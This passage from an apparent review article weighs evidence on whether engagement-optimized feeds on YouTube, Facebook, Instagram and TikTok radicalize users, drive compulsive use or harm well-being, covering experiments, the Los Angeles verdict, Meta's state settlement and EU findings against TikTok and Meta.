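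The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but they had no substantial effect on policy opinions, hostility between parties or trust in the media. Moderates did respond to the first video they were given, so the videos themselves could persuade. Liu and colleagues argue that even "heavy-handed" changes to recommendations have limited effects and that the burden of proof has shifted to people who say algorithms polarize.

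The treatment was milder than that description suggests. If a participant picks at random from four recommendations, four times in a row, an average of two of the four chosen videos will take the same side as the first video when the recommendations are balanced. With slanted recommendations the average is only about 2.5, because once the participant switches sides, later recommendations favour the new side. Real participants didn't choose at random, but the experiment still tested a small difference in a short session. People watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

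The fourth experiment is less open to this objection because participants could not steer away from the videos, but it was also brief. Liu and colleagues also mention a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges towards balanced news changed what people watched without detectably changing their attitudes. Anyone who claims that recommendations quickly polarize large numbers of people now needs to provide evidence for it. However, changing an opinion about the minimum wage is very different from becoming an extremist, and the experiments did not follow anyone for long enough to see that kind of change.

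### YouTube before 2019

Tufekci made her argument in 2018, and YouTube has since changed its recommender. In January 2019 it said it would begin reducing recommendations of "borderline" content, such as videos claiming the earth is flat. By June it had reported that people spent 50% less time watching such content through recommendations, and in December it reported a 70% fall for recommendations from channels people didn't subscribe to. Chen and colleagues note that nobody had independently checked these figures against behavioural data.

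If the figures are right, recommendations had previously led to between two and three times as much borderline viewing. This is some of the better evidence for the critics, because it suggests that a system built to win engagement was spreading material the company did not want to promote. But a fall of 70% isn't enough to make a common event rare. If the rabbit-hole events that Chen and colleagues counted had fallen by the same proportion, they would have gone from about one visit in 3,000 to one in 10,000 in 2020. This estimate is rough because borderline videos and extremist channels are different categories.

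Later studies can't settle what the old system did. Ribeiro and colleagues collected their recommendations from May to July 2019, after YouTube's first announcement. Hosseinmardi's team says that nobody outside the company could recreate the earlier YouTube to test it with bots. To get around this, Liu and colleagues tested recommendations more slanted than YouTube's current ones, but this wasn't the system people had used for years. The people most open to extremist videos may also have found them before 2019. By 2020 they would have been subscribers, and would have looked like people who had always wanted such videos.

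The browsing records from 2016 to 2018 are the most direct evidence on the earlier period. They show a small far-right audience that arrived by many routes, which makes mass radicalization through recommendations unlikely even then. They don't rule out a smaller effect.

Evidence from YouTube's older format may not carry over to TikTok, YouTube Shorts and similar feeds. In the browsing records, subscriptions and links from other sites accounted for much of the extremist viewing. In a short-video feed, one clip follows another without the viewer choosing it, so what people watch depends more on the ranking. People also watch these feeds mostly on phones, which none of the browsing studies covered.

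### Rare cases

Some people do describe being radicalized on YouTube. Ribeiro and colleagues cite Caleb Cain, whose account of his path to the far right became well known. His account is consistent with the average results. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say that their findings apply to the population and reveal little about individuals or small groups. The bot experiment copied only 32 centrists, so if one centrist in a hundred had a history that led YouTube to recommend extremist videos, the sample would have a 72% chance of including none of them. Chen and colleagues saw 1% of participants reach an extremist channel, which would correspond to more than two million American adults, though most of them presumably watched a video and moved on.

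A better way to study rare cases is to start with people who have become more extreme and look back at what they watched. For *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later. They asked how far people would support illegal or violent action for their side on issues such as abortion and immigration. They labelled people "more extreme" if their score rose by more than about 1.45 points on a seven-point scale. They had enough YouTube records to compare 52 of these people with 286 whose views had stayed about the same.

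The videos that the 52 watched contained 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance. The channels they favoured produced 39.8% more angry language than those the other group favoured. Over time, what channels produced predicted what people watched better than the reverse, although among the more extreme group anger had an influence in both directions. This is consistent with creators learning what wins an audience, but it does not isolate the recommender's effect.

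Among people who became more extreme, exposure to angry language fell by 31% between the first and last quarters of the year, while it rose by 11% in the other group. This is evidence against the rabbit hole, because if increasingly angry videos were drawing people in, exposure should have risen among those who became more extreme. But the decline could also mean that the important viewing happened before the study began. The differences are also uncertain, because the significance tests treat a huge number of resampled videos as independent when they come from only 52 people.

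The study also lacks data on YouTube's recommendations, so it cannot distinguish viewers whom the algorithm led to extremist channels from those who went looking for them. YouTube could tell these two groups apart using its own logs, by comparing the recommendations people received before first watching an extremist channel with those it gave to similar viewers who never watched one.

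## Compulsive use and well-being

Few YouTube viewers end up on extremist channels, but many ordinary users think they spend too long on their feeds. Overuse is also more closely tied to what a feed optimizes, because a ranker is designed to increase use, while any hostility it spreads is a side effect. Some of the extra use is presumably worth having. The rest supports the fourth premise only if it leaves people worse off, and it is evidence about narrow optimizers only if it comes from the ranking and not from notifications, endless scrolling, messages from friends or comparison with other people's lives.

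### Three meanings of addiction

Writers use "addiction" to mean a clinical disorder, a habit, or use beyond what a person would have chosen in advance, and they often present evidence for one as evidence for another. *DSM-5*, the American psychiatric diagnostic manual, recognizes gambling disorder, in which people keep gambling despite the harm and struggle to stop. It has no entry for social media addiction, and Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note in *Digital addiction* that researchers still disagree about how to define it. Some users may well meet a sensible definition, but a survey respondent's or plaintiff's claim to be addicted is not a diagnosis.

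Economists use the other two meanings, habit and self-control problems. A habit exists when using something now makes a person use it more later. This can be harmless, as when someone learns their way around a site and gets more out of it. A person has a self-control problem when they use something more than they would have chosen in advance. Someone who decides at breakfast to spend half an hour on Instagram that evening, and then spends 90 minutes, has overused it by an hour. This measure treats the plan as the standard, much as the theory of impulsive and considered choice does, but it can't show that the plan was wise.

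Questionnaires about addiction measure it loosely. In a 2020 survey of 1,933 American smartphone users by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 84% often or always had at least one sign of moderate addiction, and 41% had at least one sign of severe addiction. The moderate signs include checking one's phone on waking, which over 70% did. Yet most respondents thought their phone made their life better, and only 19% thought it made their life worse. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phone, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

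### Paying people to stop, and letting them stop themselves

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital Addiction*, 2021; final version 2022) ran an experiment to measure habit and self-control directly, using participants recruited through ads on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The paper counts all six as social media, although much of what people do in a browser is not social media use.

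For three weeks, the team paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments ended, the group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. This lasting reduction is the evidence for habit, because it shows that using the apps less for a while had weakened the desire to use them.

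To test self-control, the team gave a separately drawn random group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, so people chose it before they were tempted, and in most cases they could not immediately override it. Nobody paid participants to use the tool, but it reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and 78% of them kept limits that actually restricted them until the final weeks. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which someone with no self-control problem would have no reason to do.

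The experiment may have created some of this demand. Before it began, about a quarter of participants said they were interested in setting limits, but 89% of those who received the tool used it, after surveys guided them in choosing limits that matched their ideal screen time. Allcott and colleagues reply that a wish to please the researchers might explain a single choice but is unlikely to explain keeping to it for 12 weeks, and that the people who used limits most also showed other signs of a self-control problem. They accept that the tool would have had less effect without the guidance. The possibility of created demand therefore casts more doubt on whether limits would work as a policy than on whether people overuse their phones.

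Participants also correctly predicted that the payments would have a lasting effect, but they did little with this knowledge. Someone who expects this effect and learns that payments start in three weeks should cut down early to make the paid weeks easier. Participants cut down early by only 12% as much as the team's model predicts for someone who takes full account of habit. The control group also kept underestimating its future use by about six minutes a day, even though the team had just reminded people of their recent totals.

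### From 22 minutes to a third of all use

The best-known figure from the experiment is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The figure comes from a model that adds the effect of habit to the 22-minute daily reduction that the team measured from limits.

Roughly, the model works like a multiplier. Suppose weak self-control adds 22 minutes a day directly, and every extra minute of regular use makes a person want a further 0.54 minutes. The total is then

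22 × (1 + 0.54 + 0.54² + …) = 22 / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 48 minutes

The value 0.54 is the one that reproduces the published totals, and the real model has more parts. It assumes, for instance, that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and that habits decay at a constant rate. It also assumes that the limits removed the whole self-control problem. Allcott and colleagues call this conservative, because any remaining problem would add to the 48 minutes. Most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave a larger figure, as did re-weighting the sample to resemble the American population.

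The 31% figure may be too high. If weaker habits eventually double the effect of a limit, the effect should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it declined slightly. The team suggests that some participants lost motivation, which is plausible and could have hidden a growing effect. Still, the experiment measured only the 16%, so that figure is safer to quote.

People vary widely around both averages. By the model's estimate, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

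The 2026 paper mainly updates the interpretation of the same experiment. It warns that the old estimate may be too low for current apps, because short videos have become much more popular since 2020 and may be among the most engaging content on platforms. The team has also used the original data to compare types of limit. Some participants could extend a limit immediately, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all. A short wait may be enough if temptation passes quickly.

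The paper also estimates that overuse from self-control problems costs each user about $4.62 every three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year across 254 million American users. But estimates of what a single platform is worth to its users run from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. On these figures, people gain far more from having social media than they lose by overusing it. This is possible because the minutes a person would cut are the ones they value least. The comparison leaves out effects on other people, such as users who stay only because everyone else does.

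### What happens when people leave

In the 2020 experiment, the payments raised an index of self-reported well-being by 0.09 SD and the limits raised it by 0.04 SD, though the second effect was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement was in concentration and freedom from distraction. Neither treatment detectably changed happiness, satisfaction with life, depression or anxiety.

Giving up a platform entirely has had effects of about the same size. In a 2018 experiment that Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow published in 2020, people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks improved by 0.09 SD on a broad index of well-being. The much larger deactivation experiment before the 2020 election, whose political results were described earlier, also included an index of self-reported happiness, depression and anxiety. Six weeks without Facebook improved that index by 0.060 SD,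 and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The comparison group also deactivated for the first week, so these figures are the effect of five additional weeks away. In an exploratory analysis, the benefit of leaving Instagram was mainly among women under 25.

A change of this size is hardly noticeable in one person. Allcott and colleagues offer a more generous comparison, in which 0.09 SD is 25% to 40% of the effect of treatments such as self-help therapy and group training. That is a decent result for something free, though therapy is meant for people with a problem to treat and these experiments took in ordinary users. Participants also knew that they had left social media, and those who believed it was bad for them may have expected to feel better without it and may have reported feeling better for that reason.

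Evidence from Facebook's early years avoids some of these difficulties. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, and Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges that did not yet have it. An index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations when Facebook arrived. The students had not volunteered for an experiment. Students at each college joined at about the same time, so the estimate includes effects they had on one another. The comparison removes differences between colleges that stayed constant, but colleges that gained access early may also have differed from the others in ways that changed over time.

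In 2005 Facebook was a set of profile pages, with no feed to rank until News Feed launched in September 2006. Braghieri and colleagues attribute the harm largely to students comparing themselves unfavourably with others, which requires only that they can see one another's profiles. Social media thus seems able to damage mental health about as much as any of the experiments has found, even without an optimizer choosing what people see.

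| Study | What changed | Well-being or mental health | What the result concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, 2020 | 39% less time on six apps | Better by 0.09 SD | Everything in the apps |
| Self-set limits, 2020 | 16% less time on six apps | Better by 0.04 SD, not significant | Everything in the apps |
| Deactivation, 2018 | Four weeks without Facebook | Better by 0.09 SD | Whole platform |
| Deactivation, 2020 | Five extra weeks without Facebook or Instagram | Better by about 0.05 SD | Whole platform |
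| Colleges, 2004–2006 | Arrival of Facebook | Worse by 0.085 SD | Whole platform, before it had a feed |
| Stray and colleagues, 2024–2025 | Altered rankings on three platforms | No detectable change | Ranking and added posts |

### What the recommender contributes

Only the experiment in the last row of the table isolates the effect of what people see in a feed from that of the rest of the platform, and its result was null. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a benefit as big as that of quitting Facebook. But the new rankings were designed to reduce division rather than compulsive use. They also did not reach phones and barely changed how long people spent on the sites.

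Ranking affects how long people stay, since the people whom Guess and colleagues switched to a chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. But a drop in time spent is not necessarily a drop in overuse, and Allcott and colleagues treat distinguishing the two as a central problem for policy. They call a feature addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment, and merely engaging if users would be glad to have it.

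By that definition, the evidence that algorithmic ranking is addictive is suggestive at best. YouGov found that Americans prefer chronological to algorithmic feeds, which points towards addiction, but survey respondents don't have to act on their answers. Most people also keep the algorithmic feed on X and other platforms that let them switch, though many may not know about the setting.

A decisive experiment would combine the two methods. Researchers would randomly assign people to an algorithmic or a chronological feed and give a random half of each group a tool for setting limits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people without limits spend 60 minutes a day on the algorithmic feed and 45 on the chronological one, and that limits reduce these to 45 and 40. Self-control problems would account for 15 minutes of use on the algorithmic feed and five on the chronological one. Of the 15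 minutes ranking added, ten would be overuse and five would be time people were content to spend. If limits cut both groups' use by the same amount, ranking would make a feed more engaging without making it more addictive. Browser extensions can already reorder feeds, and the Allcott team's app can enforce limits, but nobody seems to have combined them.

### The dispute over adolescents

Much of the public argument concerns teenagers, whom none of these experiments studied. Participants in the experiment with payments and limits were 34 years old on average. The results were similar among those under 30, but Allcott and colleagues say they cannot draw direct conclusions about people under 18 from their data. Teenagers may form habits more easily and recognize them less, but they may also gain more from contact with friends.

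The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt makes the best-known case for serious harm in his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation*. Depression among adolescents, especially girls, began to rise in the early 2010s, as smartphones and social media became part of their daily lives, and it rose in several countries with different schools and economies. In the US government's survey of high schools, the share of girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 47% in 2019, before the pandemic. Girls who use social media heavily are more likely to be depressed than those who use it lightly. On this view, experiments with adults confirm that part of the link is causal, but they understate it because a teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends who are still online.

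Sceptics answer that the correlations are tiny. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Unhappy teenagers may also turn to their phones, which would produce the correlation even if the phones did no harm. Scientific American notes evidence that young people who use social media in moderation score higher on well-being than those who don't use it at all. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research in 2023 and did not find support for the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

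The two sides disagree less about the size of the association than they appear to. If technology use accounts for 0.4% of the variation in happiness, the correlation is about 0.06, so a teenager whose use is one standard deviation above average would be about 0.06 standard deviations less happy. Adults who went several weeks without Facebook gained a similar amount, and critics of social media cite this kind of result as evidence of harm. Haidt and others also object that the 0.4% covers all digital technology, including television and computers, and that the association is stronger when only girls and social media are considered.

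Effects of this size could explain part of the rise in teenage unhappiness. If sadness follows a bell curve and girls report it above a fixed threshold, a rise from 36% to 47% requires an average shift of about 0.28 SD. Effects between 0.05 and 0.09 SD would account for between a sixth and a third of that shift. This estimate could easily be wrong in either direction, because the effects were measured in adults over a few weeks, but it shows that a small effect on each person could account for a noticeable share of a national trend. Most of the rise would still need another explanation, unless the effects are larger in teenagers than in adults.

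School phone bans are another source of evidence. Allcott and colleagues count at least 37 American states with laws or policies restricting phones in schools by May 2026, and cite several studies in which restrictions improved pupils' well-being, academic performance or both. A ban removes games, messages and cameras as well as feeds, so these improvements may not be due to removing feeds alone.

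Hardly any of this evidence concerns ranking. Instagram, which is central to the case for harm, showed posts in chronological order until 2016, when teenage depression was already rising. Facebook was ranking its feed by then, so the timing doesn't rule out recommenders as a contributor. The most direct evidence about a recommender comes from TikTok. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes two Amnesty International studies which found that TikTok's "For You" feed can draw children who engage with videos about mental health into a stream of depressive and suicidal content. Amnesty also interviewed young people and bereaved parents who blamed the feed for making teenagers' struggles worse. Like the audits of YouTube, these studies can't establish how a child would have fared with a different feed, but few people would want to risk showing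 a depressed teenager a stream of videos about suicide.

### The Los Angeles trial

American courts have considered the question through individual injury claims. Jury selection in the first such case to reach a verdict began in Los Angeles in January 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M., had sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, and the last two settled before the trial. CPR's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction* (2026) reports that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and told the jury that she had been on social media "all day long" as a child. Her lawyers blamed design features such as endless feeds.

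On 25 March, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff (Fortune, 2026). It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment because, according to Global News, it had decided that the companies acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Meta responded that nobody can link teenage mental health to a single app. Google's spokesman objected that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026).

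In June, the judge refused Meta and Google's request to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies have since appealed.

The verdict is a limited finding about cause. A civil jury decides what is more likely than not, and under California law a substantial factor has to be more than trivial but need not be the only cause or even the largest. The jury could accept that K.G.M. had other troubles and still find the companies liable. It did not have to decide how many other children the platforms have harmed. Her case is compatible with the small average effects in the experiments, because an average of 0.05 SD can include a few people who suffer a great deal. The verdict also doesn't rule out that she is mistaken about what caused her illness, since no jury can compare a plaintiff with the same person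 brought up without Instagram.

The larger difficulty for the argument about narrow optimizers is that the jury judged the platforms' designs as a whole. Infinite scroll and autoplay are ways of presenting content, and a platform could combine either with a chronological feed. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, quotes the law professor Gregory Dickinson, who thinks the companies have decent defences on causation because a plaintiff would find it hard to show that one specific feature caused her harm. He adds that this is a subtle argument to make to a jury that dislikes the defendant.

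That may be why so few cases have gone further. California courts have grouped more than 3,000 lawsuits, and a federal court has grouped more than 3,000 others. The judges planned to try a few representative cases so that both sides could estimate what the rest were worth. But the plaintiff in a case due for trial in July settled with three companies and dropped her claim against Meta. By early November, all four companies had settled with the next two plaintiffs. Bansal quotes another law professor, Eric Goldman, who compares the test cases to a statistical sample that the parties keep opting out of. One verdict is a very small sample, and the settlements don't add to it because they aren't admissions of liability.

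The states' case against Meta also ended in a settlement. Twenty-nine states had sued in 2023, alleging that Meta built features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, likes and appearance-altering filters to exploit adolescents' vulnerabilities. Meta denied the allegations but settled within ten days of the trial's start in August 2026. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the main agreement at up to $17.1 billion, and the total at roughly $18 billion with a separate Texas settlement. According to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, Meta agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., hidden "like" counts and a ban on cosmetic-surgery filters. It will also offer young users a feed without personalization. The agreement treats the recommender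 as one of several suspected causes of harm and makes turning it off optional, whereas only a parent can lift the time limits.

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about safety, in a case that centred on child predators rather than addiction.

### European action on addictive design

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks that their design creates and to take reasonable measures against them, so a platform can break the law even if no one proves that it injured anyone. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its recommender could harm users (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It said that TikTok had disregarded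 signs of compulsive use, such as the time that minors spend on the app at night, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. The Allcott experiment supports that last criticism, because its limits worked and most participants could not immediately override them.

In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding against Instagram and Facebook. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) reports that the Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented", and argues that the decision's legal basis is contestable.

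On 6 November the Commission also provisionally found that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it TikTok's feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the alleged breach is again a failure to assess and reduce a risk. The Commission has said that such feeds can harm mental health, which is a weaker claim than saying that TikTok's feed has harmed it. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before a final decision. A fine could reach 6% of annual turnover. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, noted in February that TikTok's parent company had hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

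The remedy is more relevant to the second premise than the accusation is. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that regulators want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time to recommend videos and to give more weight to preferences users state explicitly. This is the closest any court or regulator has come to demanding that a company replace its proxy objective. If TikTok complied, it could introduce the new ranking to a random half of its European users first, leaving scrolling, autoplay and notifications as they are. Any difference between the two halves in late-night use, or in how many people set limits for themselves, would then be due to the ranking.

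## From effects on individuals to harm across a society

The fourth premise is that the changes feeds cause are harmful and extend across whole societies. Most of the experiments on politics and well-being found average effects of around 0.1 SD or less. Effects that small could still do serious harm if they pushed many more people in a very large population past a dangerous threshold. The average effect could also be larger when everyone's feed changes than when only a few thousand people's feeds do, if users, creators and publishers influence one another.

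### Small shifts and rare extremes

Suppose that willingness to use political violence follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that people are dangerous when they are more than three standard deviations (SD) above the average. In a country of 100 million, about 135,000 people are above that line. If a feed moves everyone up by 0.1 SD, people who were between 2.9 and three SD also cross it, and the total rises to about 187,000. A small change in the average person has therefore increased the dangerous group by 38%.

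| Threshold | People above it, per 100 million | After everyone shifts by 0.1 SD | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old average | 50,000,000 | 53,980,000 | 8% |
| 2 SD above | 2,275,000 | 2,872,000 | 26% |
| 3 SD above | 135,000 | 187,000 | 38% |
| 4 SD above | 3,200 | 4,800 | 52% |

An increase in the number of people with extreme scores would be very hard to detect. An experiment needs about 1,600 people per group to detect a 0.1 SD shift in the average, but about 95,000 per group to detect the resulting increase in people more than three SD above the original average.

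The arithmetic holds only if everyone shifts by the same amount, including people who are already extreme. If the feed moves only people near the middle, the number of people above the line stays the same. The spread also has to stay the same, because a spread 3.3% narrower would cancel the whole increase. A spread about 3.4% wider would produce the same increase with no change in the average, and that increase would not show up in a study that reported only averages.

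We also don't know whether political traits follow a bell curve this far from the average. The usual measure of affective polarization can't, because it has a maximum. In the earlier example, the average gap is 50 points and the SD is 25, so the largest possible gap, 100 points, is only two SDs above the average, and nobody can be more than three SDs above it. A survey score is also a poor guide to whether someone would attack another person.

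For hostility between parties, 0.1 SD is a high estimate. Stray and colleagues found a change of 0.027 SD after six months of altered rankings, and *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* links Twitter use to a 0.03 SD rise in the same person's polarization. A shift of 0.03 SD would put about 14,000 more people above the line, rather than 52,000. That could still matter a great deal if those people were really dangerous, but the shift would have to last and reach the extremes, and no experiment has shown that.

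### When everyone's feed changes

An equilibrium effect appears only when everyone's feed changes and users, creators and publishers adapt to one another. Field experiments on individuals mostly miss such effects because they change the feeds of only a few thousand people. Those people's friends keep writing the same posts, and newspapers don't rewrite their headlines for so small an audience. Facebook changed everyone's feed in 2018, and one Polish party responded by making far more of its posts negative. Such adaptation affects both groups in an experiment, so comparing the groups cancels it out.

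A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a feed shifts each person directly by d, and that each person also moves by a fraction m of the average shift among the people around them. The total shift is then

d + md + m²d + … = d/(1 − m)

If d is 0.03 SD and m is 0.5, the total is 0.06 SD, twice what an experiment on scattered individuals would find. But affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 1.1 SD since the late 1970s. To get from 0.03 to 1.1, m would have to be about 0.97, meaning people would adopt almost all of any change in those around them. It seems unlikely that ordinary conversation has that much influence. Changes in what politicians and broadcasters do could make up some of the difference. Years of exposure could too, although the six-month experiment showed no sign that effects build up.

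Experiments can also overstate lasting harm. The emotional effects that Piccardi and colleagues found disappeared within a day after the changes ended, and people may get used to a harsher feed. Adaptation can also counteract the direct effect, which makes m negative in the model. For instance, an insulting headline stands out when rival headlines are polite, but much less once every publisher writes insulting headlines.

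### Rankings that respond to the crowd

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* measured one equilibrium effect directly by letting each participant's choices alter what later participants saw. In the main experiment, 1,534 Americans looked at lists of ten news stories about a single event, with outlets ranging from strongly left to strongly right. They clicked on one story and said whether they would like or share it. Popular stories moved up the list for the next person.

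Under the neutral rule, each click gave a story one point and everyone saw the same ranking. The second rule added a further 100 points for a like or share, and showed people on the left, in the centre and on the right separate rankings based only on their own group's behaviour. About 250 people, one after another, shaped each list. Under the second rule, left- and right-leaning users both clicked about 20% more on extreme stories from their own side, mostly in place of centrist news. For right-leaning users, strongly right-wing stories rose from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2. Centrists' clicks did not change significantly.

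In a preliminary experiment with 432 people, those with extreme views liked or shared about half of what they clicked on, and the others between 30% and 40%. At a rate of 50%, a click is worth 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 51 points on average, and at 35% it is worth 36. The most extreme users therefore have about 1.4 times as much influence over the list as more moderate users. The items they choose rise to the top, where moderate users are more likely to click on them.

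An experiment that changed the ranking for isolated individuals would not have detected this effect, because it depends on other people's behaviour. The effect also comes from the scoring rule, so it is some of the better evidence that optimizing for engagement can do collective harm. But the effect is on what people read during a short task, and the study did not measure whether their attitudes changed. The team tested the engagement reward and the separate rankings only in combination. In its simulations, separating the groups polarized reading more than the reward did. With only three lists for each topic and rule, chance could also have affected the size of the result.

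Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, reached a conclusion less favourable to the argument about optimizers. They simulated a platform with 500 users, each played by a language model with a profile based on a real American survey respondent. The users could post, repost and follow one another. Over 10,000 steps, they sorted themselves by party until roughly 92% of follows were within the same group. The most-followed tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers, and more partisan users had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

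Larooij and Törnberg's program used a crude form of engagement ranking, so their statement that these problems arose without recommendation algorithms isn't quite right. Half of each user's timeline came from strangers, and the program favoured strangers' posts that had many reposts. Their chronological version, which showed strangers' posts newest first, is a better test. In that version, segregation by party did not fall and the link between partisanship and influence became stronger, but inequality in followers fell sharply. The Gini coefficient for followers, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same number to 1 when one user has them all, dropped from 0.83 to 0.51.

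In this simulation, engagement ranking concentrated attention but did not cause the segregation. Larooij and Törnberg attribute the segregation to reposting, which introduces people to new accounts through those they already follow, so that emotional and partisan reactions gradually determine who follows whom. That is plausible, but the artificial users may simply have reproduced what language models have learned about partisans. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) notes that such agents may vary less than people do, and that results can change between repeated tests. Larooij and Törnberg call their findings a starting point. The two studies are compatible if people sort themselves by party under any ranking, and rewarding engagement then makes what each group reads more extreme. The studies point in different directions on whether ranking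 favours extreme voices, and the experiment with human participants deserves more weight.

### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

How other people spend their time can also make someone worse off, regardless of any political effects. Economists usually measure a platform's value by asking how much someone would need to be paid to give it up. This method assumes that a person who leaves is no worse off than if the platform had never existed. That is reasonable for soap, but not for an app that all of a person's friends use to make plans.

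Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, using a procedure that gave the students a financial reason to answer honestly. Each student first named a price for deactivating on their own, then a price for deactivating when all participating students at their university were being paid to do the same. Finally, they said whether they would pay, or would need to be paid, to have everyone deactivate, including themselves. The team told students it would carry out the mass deactivation at any university where it recruited two-thirds of the students.

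| Average value of four weeks of the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To a user, if others stay | $59 | $47 |
| To a user, if other participants leave | $40 | $36 |
| To a user, compared with nobody having it | −$28 | −$10 |
| To a student without an account, compared with nobody having it | −$67 | −$39 |

The average student on TikTok would want $59 to quit while others stayed, but would pay $28 for everyone to quit. Both figures make sense if being the only one without TikTok is $87 worse than nobody having it. Using the app recovers $59 of that loss, so each student has a good reason to stay, even though the app's existence leaves the average user $28 worse off. By this measure, 64% of TikTok's active users and 48% of Instagram's would be better off without the platform. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a collective trap. The most common reason users gave for staying was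 fear of missing out.

The team ran the same procedure with map apps to check whether students were expressing a general dislike of technology companies or of other people's phone habits. The students placed a large positive value on everyone having the map apps. They put the chances of the mass deactivation happening at about 45% for Instagram, so some may have doubted it would happen, but those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less. The final version, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), still finds a positive value by the standard measure and a negative value after including the harm to people who stay away.

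This is good evidence of collective harm, at least among students, who probably suffer more than most people from being left out. It is weak evidence about narrow optimizers, because a chronological Instagram would also leave non-users out, and none of the prices measures the effect of the ranking separately from the rest of the app. But the trap weakens the safeguard that return visits provide in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Trapped users keep coming back because staying away has become worse, and a retention metric counts them as satisfied.

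### Polarization across ages and countries

If feeds have divided whole societies, historical data should show the division. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?*, looked for it by comparing age groups. In 2012 about 80% of Americans aged 18 to 39 used social media, compared with less than 20% of those aged 75 and over. Yet between 1996 and 2012 an index of nine measures of polarization rose by 0.38 points among the oldest group and by only 0.05 among the youngest. In their later summary for the Cato Institute, which extends the comparison to 2016 and uses slightly different age groups and measures, polarization rose twice as much among people aged 65 and over as among those under 40.

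Social media might polarize older people indirectly, if young users push politicians and broadcasters towards the extremes and older people follow. Boxell and colleagues accept that this could happen but say that the indirect effect would have to be quite large relative to the direct one. If the indirect effect were equal for everyone, the young would still have changed more, because they get the direct effect as well. For social media to explain the figures, changes in politics and television would have to affect the old much more than the young, or the few older people online would have to be far more susceptible. Television makes the first possibility fairly plausible, but nobody has shown that feeds changed television in this way.

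The study is also a better test of the internet than of recommenders. Facebook had no feed until 2006, so much of the rise among older people came before engagement ranking could have caused it. Feeds could have contributed later, but they could not have started the trend.

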